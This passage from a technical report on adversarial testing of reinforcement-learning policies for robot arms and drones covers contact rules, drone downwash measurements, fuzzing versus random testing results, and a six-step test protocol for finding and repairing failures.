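Any contact between two cars on a highway is a failure, but some arm tasks require contact. An arm that hands a tool to a person has to touch something the person is holding, and two arms carrying a panel stay in contact through it for the whole task. If the test counts every contact as a failure, every run of these tasks fails. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem in two of their four simulated environments, where every recorded episode met the built-in condition for ending a run, so all test methods had the same failure rate.

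The tester should list the contacts that each stage of the job allows. During a handover, for instance, the gripper may touch the tool and the person's fingers, but the robot's forearm may not touch the person. Every allowed contact needs a force limit. ISO/TS 15066 separates transient contact, where the person can pull away or recoil, from quasi-static contact, where part of the body is trapped between the robot and something else. A light push that may be harmless to a hand that is free to move could injure a hand lying on a steel table. The simulator has to represent the table and allow the hand to move to reproduce this difference.

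The list must also cover the adversary. An adversary that may not touch the workpiece can't win by pushing it off the table, the way Jian and colleagues' second arm did, and must cause failures through its position and movement, as the lead car does. If the adversary represents a person, the tester may want to relax this rule, since real workers do pick up the wrong part. Losing the part should then count as an unfinished task, and only harmful contact should count as a safety failure.

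### Disturbed air

A drone can bring down another without touching it, because its rotors push air downwards. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025) measured this effect in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, using two Crazyflies, small research quadrotors weighing about 27 g. They mounted both on force sensors, ran the motors at hovering power and moved one drone around above the other.

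When the upper drone was 13 cm directly above the lower one, the lower drone's thrust fell to 65% of what it needed to hover, while the upper drone kept 90% of its hover thrust. If the lower drone didn't respond, it would begin to fall at about 3.4 m/s², roughly a third of free-fall acceleration. To hold its altitude, it would have to raise its thrust command by about half (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and a heavily loaded drone may not have that much power in reserve.

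The affected region is tall and narrow. Directly below the upper drone, thrust recovered to at least 95% at a distance of about 62 cm. To the side, it returned to normal within about 10 cm, although fluctuations continued out to about 15 cm. The force tipping the lower drone over was strongest when the upper drone was 6.5 cm to the side rather than directly above, so that the air hit only half of the lower drone's rotors.

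Passing distance treats all directions alike, so it misses that drones need more separation vertically than horizontally. In earlier experiments, another team kept Crazyflies 60 cm apart vertically and 24 cm horizontally, a ratio of 2.5. Kiran and colleagues criticise such distances as arbitrary, but their own measurements support the vertical one. A tester can therefore divide the vertical parts of r and v by 2.5 before using the formula. A pass 3 m overhead then counts as 1.2 m, while a pass 3 m to the side still counts as 3 m. Rewarding an adversary for reducing this adjusted distance could lead it to try flying over its target.

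Kiran and colleagues express their distances in arm lengths, measured from the centre of the drone to a motor. Downwash affected thrust up to about 19 arm lengths below the drone. If the same ratio held for a larger drone with 20 cm arms, the effect would reach about 3.8 m down, and the 3 m overhead pass would be inside the disturbed air. This is a rough guide, because they tested only Crazyflies. The disturbance would also be brief in a fast crossing, since a region 1.2 m wide takes 0.15 seconds to cross at 8 m/s, and a moving drone leaves its wake behind it instead of directly below. To exploit downwash, an adversary would have to slow down, match its target's speed and stay above it.

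The simulator needs more than a table of average thrust losses. In further trials, Kiran and colleagues moved the upper drone up and down at up to 0.57 m/s. At the same separation, the lower drone had less thrust when the upper one was approaching than when it was retreating. A simulator based only on stationary measurements would therefore underestimate the effect of an adversary that drops towards its target. Neither drone flew freely and the indoor air was still, so the measurements don't show how a free drone recovers. A tester who finds a downwash failure in simulation should reproduce it with real drones before trusting it, starting with a large vertical gap.

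The fault rule has to cover these failures too. An adversary that hovers above another drone is behaving badly, but a drone the size of a Crazyflie can escape most of the downwash by moving 10 to 15 cm sideways. If the drone under test had room to move and stayed in place until it lost control, the failure shows a real weakness in its policy. A policy that receives only the horizontal distance to its neighbours could never learn to avoid the downwash, and the remedy would be to add the vertical distance to its observations.

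### More directions to move in

The adversary's network set the lead car's acceleration every 40 milliseconds. It produced an average and a spread, and the program drew the acceleration from the bell curve they defined. A drone needs three such pairs, one for each direction, and a seven-joint arm needs seven. Adding these outputs to the network is easy, but they make the space of possible actions harder to search. If each number could take only five values, there would be five possible actions per step for the car, 125 for the drone and 78,125 for the arm.

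Having the adversary make fewer decisions can make up for some of this. A ten-second crossing contains 250 steps of 40 milliseconds, but only 20 decisions if the adversary picks a new target velocity every half-second and an ordinary flight controller tracks it. An adversarial arm can likewise choose a point for its gripper and a speed, leaving the joint angles to a motion planner. The movements also become more plausible, because neither machine can jitter, but the test will miss any failure that depends on a very quick change of direction.

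Crossings are also much shorter than the five-minute drives of 2020. One training run of 2,500 drives took about 208 simulated hours, enough for 75,000 ten-second crossings. Arm tests fall in between, since a task may last from a few seconds to several minutes, and contact is slow to simulate accurately.

### Choosing the search method

Reinforcement learning, as in the car test, is an obvious choice because the adversary can respond to the policy's actions. Its main drawback is repetition. Each of Kuutti and colleagues' training runs settled on one kind of crash, and *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* (2025) criticizes trained adversaries more generally for not exploring a variety of strategies.

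The main alternative is fuzzing, which runs huge numbers of test cases and usually makes new ones by altering earlier ones. A test case here is a starting situation, such as the weather and the positions of other cars. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours on the same hardware, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. A crash counted only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test case. The most relevant results are for a learned driving policy in the CARLA simulator:

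| Method | How it chooses tests | Tests run | Crashes found | Kinds of crash behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No guidance | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Quick changes to earlier tests | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | Favours unfamiliar situations | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | Generates tests with a diffusion model | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Ends repetitive tests early | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |
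| QDFuzz | Searches for failures of different types | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash. An engineer comparing two versions of a policy might choose it, while one looking for faults to repair would learn more from G-Model. When Kang and colleagues used the crashes to improve the policies, the methods designed for variety generally gave the largest gains. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting situations, which is a good reason to use more than one.

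Random testing found more crashes than two of the five fuzzing methods in CARLA, and on two simpler tasks only MDPFuzz beat it. In one of those tasks, which used a two-legged walking robot, random testing ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours and found 8,026 crashes. SeqDivFuzz spent so long choosing what to test that it ran only about 7,400 tests in the same time and found 97 crashes.

The five repetitions were necessary because a tester who ran each method once might have picked the wrong one. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes in CARLA, with a standard deviation of about 160, so an unlucky run could easily have found fewer than random testing's average.

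The hardest part of testing a policy that rarely fails is finding the first failure. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested policies that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random trials. Rewards are little help with such policies because nearly every run earns a high one. With their method, PRT, the tester identifies the situations that look hardest, and PRT starts near those and then spreads its tests as evenly as possible. After trying 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, it tries a value near 1 because that is the furthest from any earlier test.

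| Task | Tests before first failure: random | PRT | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 658 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

These are averages over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz's 96 tests on the hill task can't include the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. On the humanoid, random testing by chance needed somewhat more tests than expected. That policy failed in 112 of 100,000 random trials, so finding a failure should take about 893 random tests on average, which makes PRT's advantage there closer to 40% than 60%. That is still a large saving for a method that needs no training and no access to the policy.

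MDPFuzz was no better than random testing on three of the four tasks in the table. Lin et al. and Kang et al. seem to disagree about it because they measured different things. A method can be slow to find its first crash and then produce thousands of variations on it. Kang et al. also used an updated version that replaced some of the original guidance with simpler rules.

PRT is suited to setting the starting conditions of an arm or drone test because engineers already know which conditions are hard. For drones, these include a high closing speed, a short time to closest approach and a neighbour directly overhead. For an arm, they include a person just outside the required separation while the arm is moving at full speed with its heaviest load. But PRT and the fuzzing methods don't change the scene once a run begins, and all of these experiments tested a single policy at a time, so they don't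 show which method is best at controlling a neighbour that reacts.

The closest evidence on that comes from MASTest, a method for testing whole teams. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a navigation task and StarCraft II. According to *FairTest* (2026), which used it for comparison, MASTest keeps a collection of test cases and creates new ones by changing actions at critical moments. It favours cases in which single agents or the whole team behave in unfamiliar ways. Ma and colleagues report that MASTest found 71% to 300% more patterns of failure than other methods in the navigation task and 50% to 500% more in StarCraft II. Percentages like these can come from small counts, since going from one pattern to six is an increase of 500%.

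Changing an action can also make it unclear whether the policy caused a failure. If the tester alters a command of the drone under test just before a collision, the altered command may be the cause. For arms and drones, the tester should therefore change only the adversary's actions. MASTest would then vary a recorded attack at the few moments that decide the outcome, such as the last second before two drones pass.

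The evidence favours combining these methods. A tester can begin with PRT to choose the starting conditions and a random adversary to find the easy failures. The tester can then use reinforcement learning to look for failures that an adversary can cause only by reacting to the policy, training several adversaries separately from different starting conditions. If they all find the same crash, changing their actions at the critical moments may reveal others. When both machines run cooperative policies, a developer with access to each policy's estimate of future reward can also use Gross and colleagues' DisQ to select promising starting positions before running the simulator.

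### A test protocol

Before the search begins, the tester should write down the adversary's limits, the failure event and the fault rule. Changing them after seeing the results makes it too easy to explain failures away. The test itself has six parts.

1. Run a random baseline with the same budget. The random adversary gets the same limits, starting conditions and computing time as the trained one, including the time spent on training. It should hold each choice for half a second or more, so that it doesn't just jitter. If its starting conditions and movements are realistic, its results can also give a statistical bound on how often the policy fails.

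2. Repeat everything with several seeds. Five runs per method is a reasonable minimum, and 20 is better when the results vary as much as MDPFuzz's did. The tester should report every run, including those that found nothing, and give the number of tests before the first failure as well as the total.

3. Replay each failure. The tester first repeats it with the same seed to make sure that it wasn't a recording error, then varies the starting positions by a few centimetres and the speeds by a few per cent. A collision that disappears with the slightest change may be real, but it is a poor candidate for a physical trial. New trials also give a fairer failure rate than the search does.

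4. Check that the policy could have avoided it. Kang and colleagues' approach of running a second policy in the same situation is cheap and works for both arms and drones. It proves that a failure was avoidable if the second policy succeeds, provided that the second policy had the same observations and the same physical limits. If the second policy also fails, the case remains open. The tester can then search for any safe sequence of commands against the recorded adversary. That search knows in advance what the adversary will do, so an escape it finds may have been impossible to choose at the time. These cases belong in a separate list for a person to review.

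5. Group the failures by cause. Kang and colleagues group crashes by the similarity of their trajectories, which is a good start, but two crashes can look alike and have different causes. Replaying a failure with one thing changed is more informative. The tester can switch off downwash, remove the sensing delay, stop the second arm in place or give the policy a fixed value for its neighbour's position. If a drone no longer crashes once the downwash is off, better right-of-way behaviour won't repair it. A thousand crashes that all disappear with the same change probably need only one repair.

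6. Train fresh adversaries after any repair. Passing a retest against the old adversaries can mean little, as the *ARC* experiments on cars showed. The new ones should start from scratch, with new seeds and the full original budget. The repaired policy also has to repeat its ordinary tests, because it may have become worse at its job or acquired new faults. Kang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random situations for this purpose before they began, and used them to check whether a policy had started to fail where it used to succeed.
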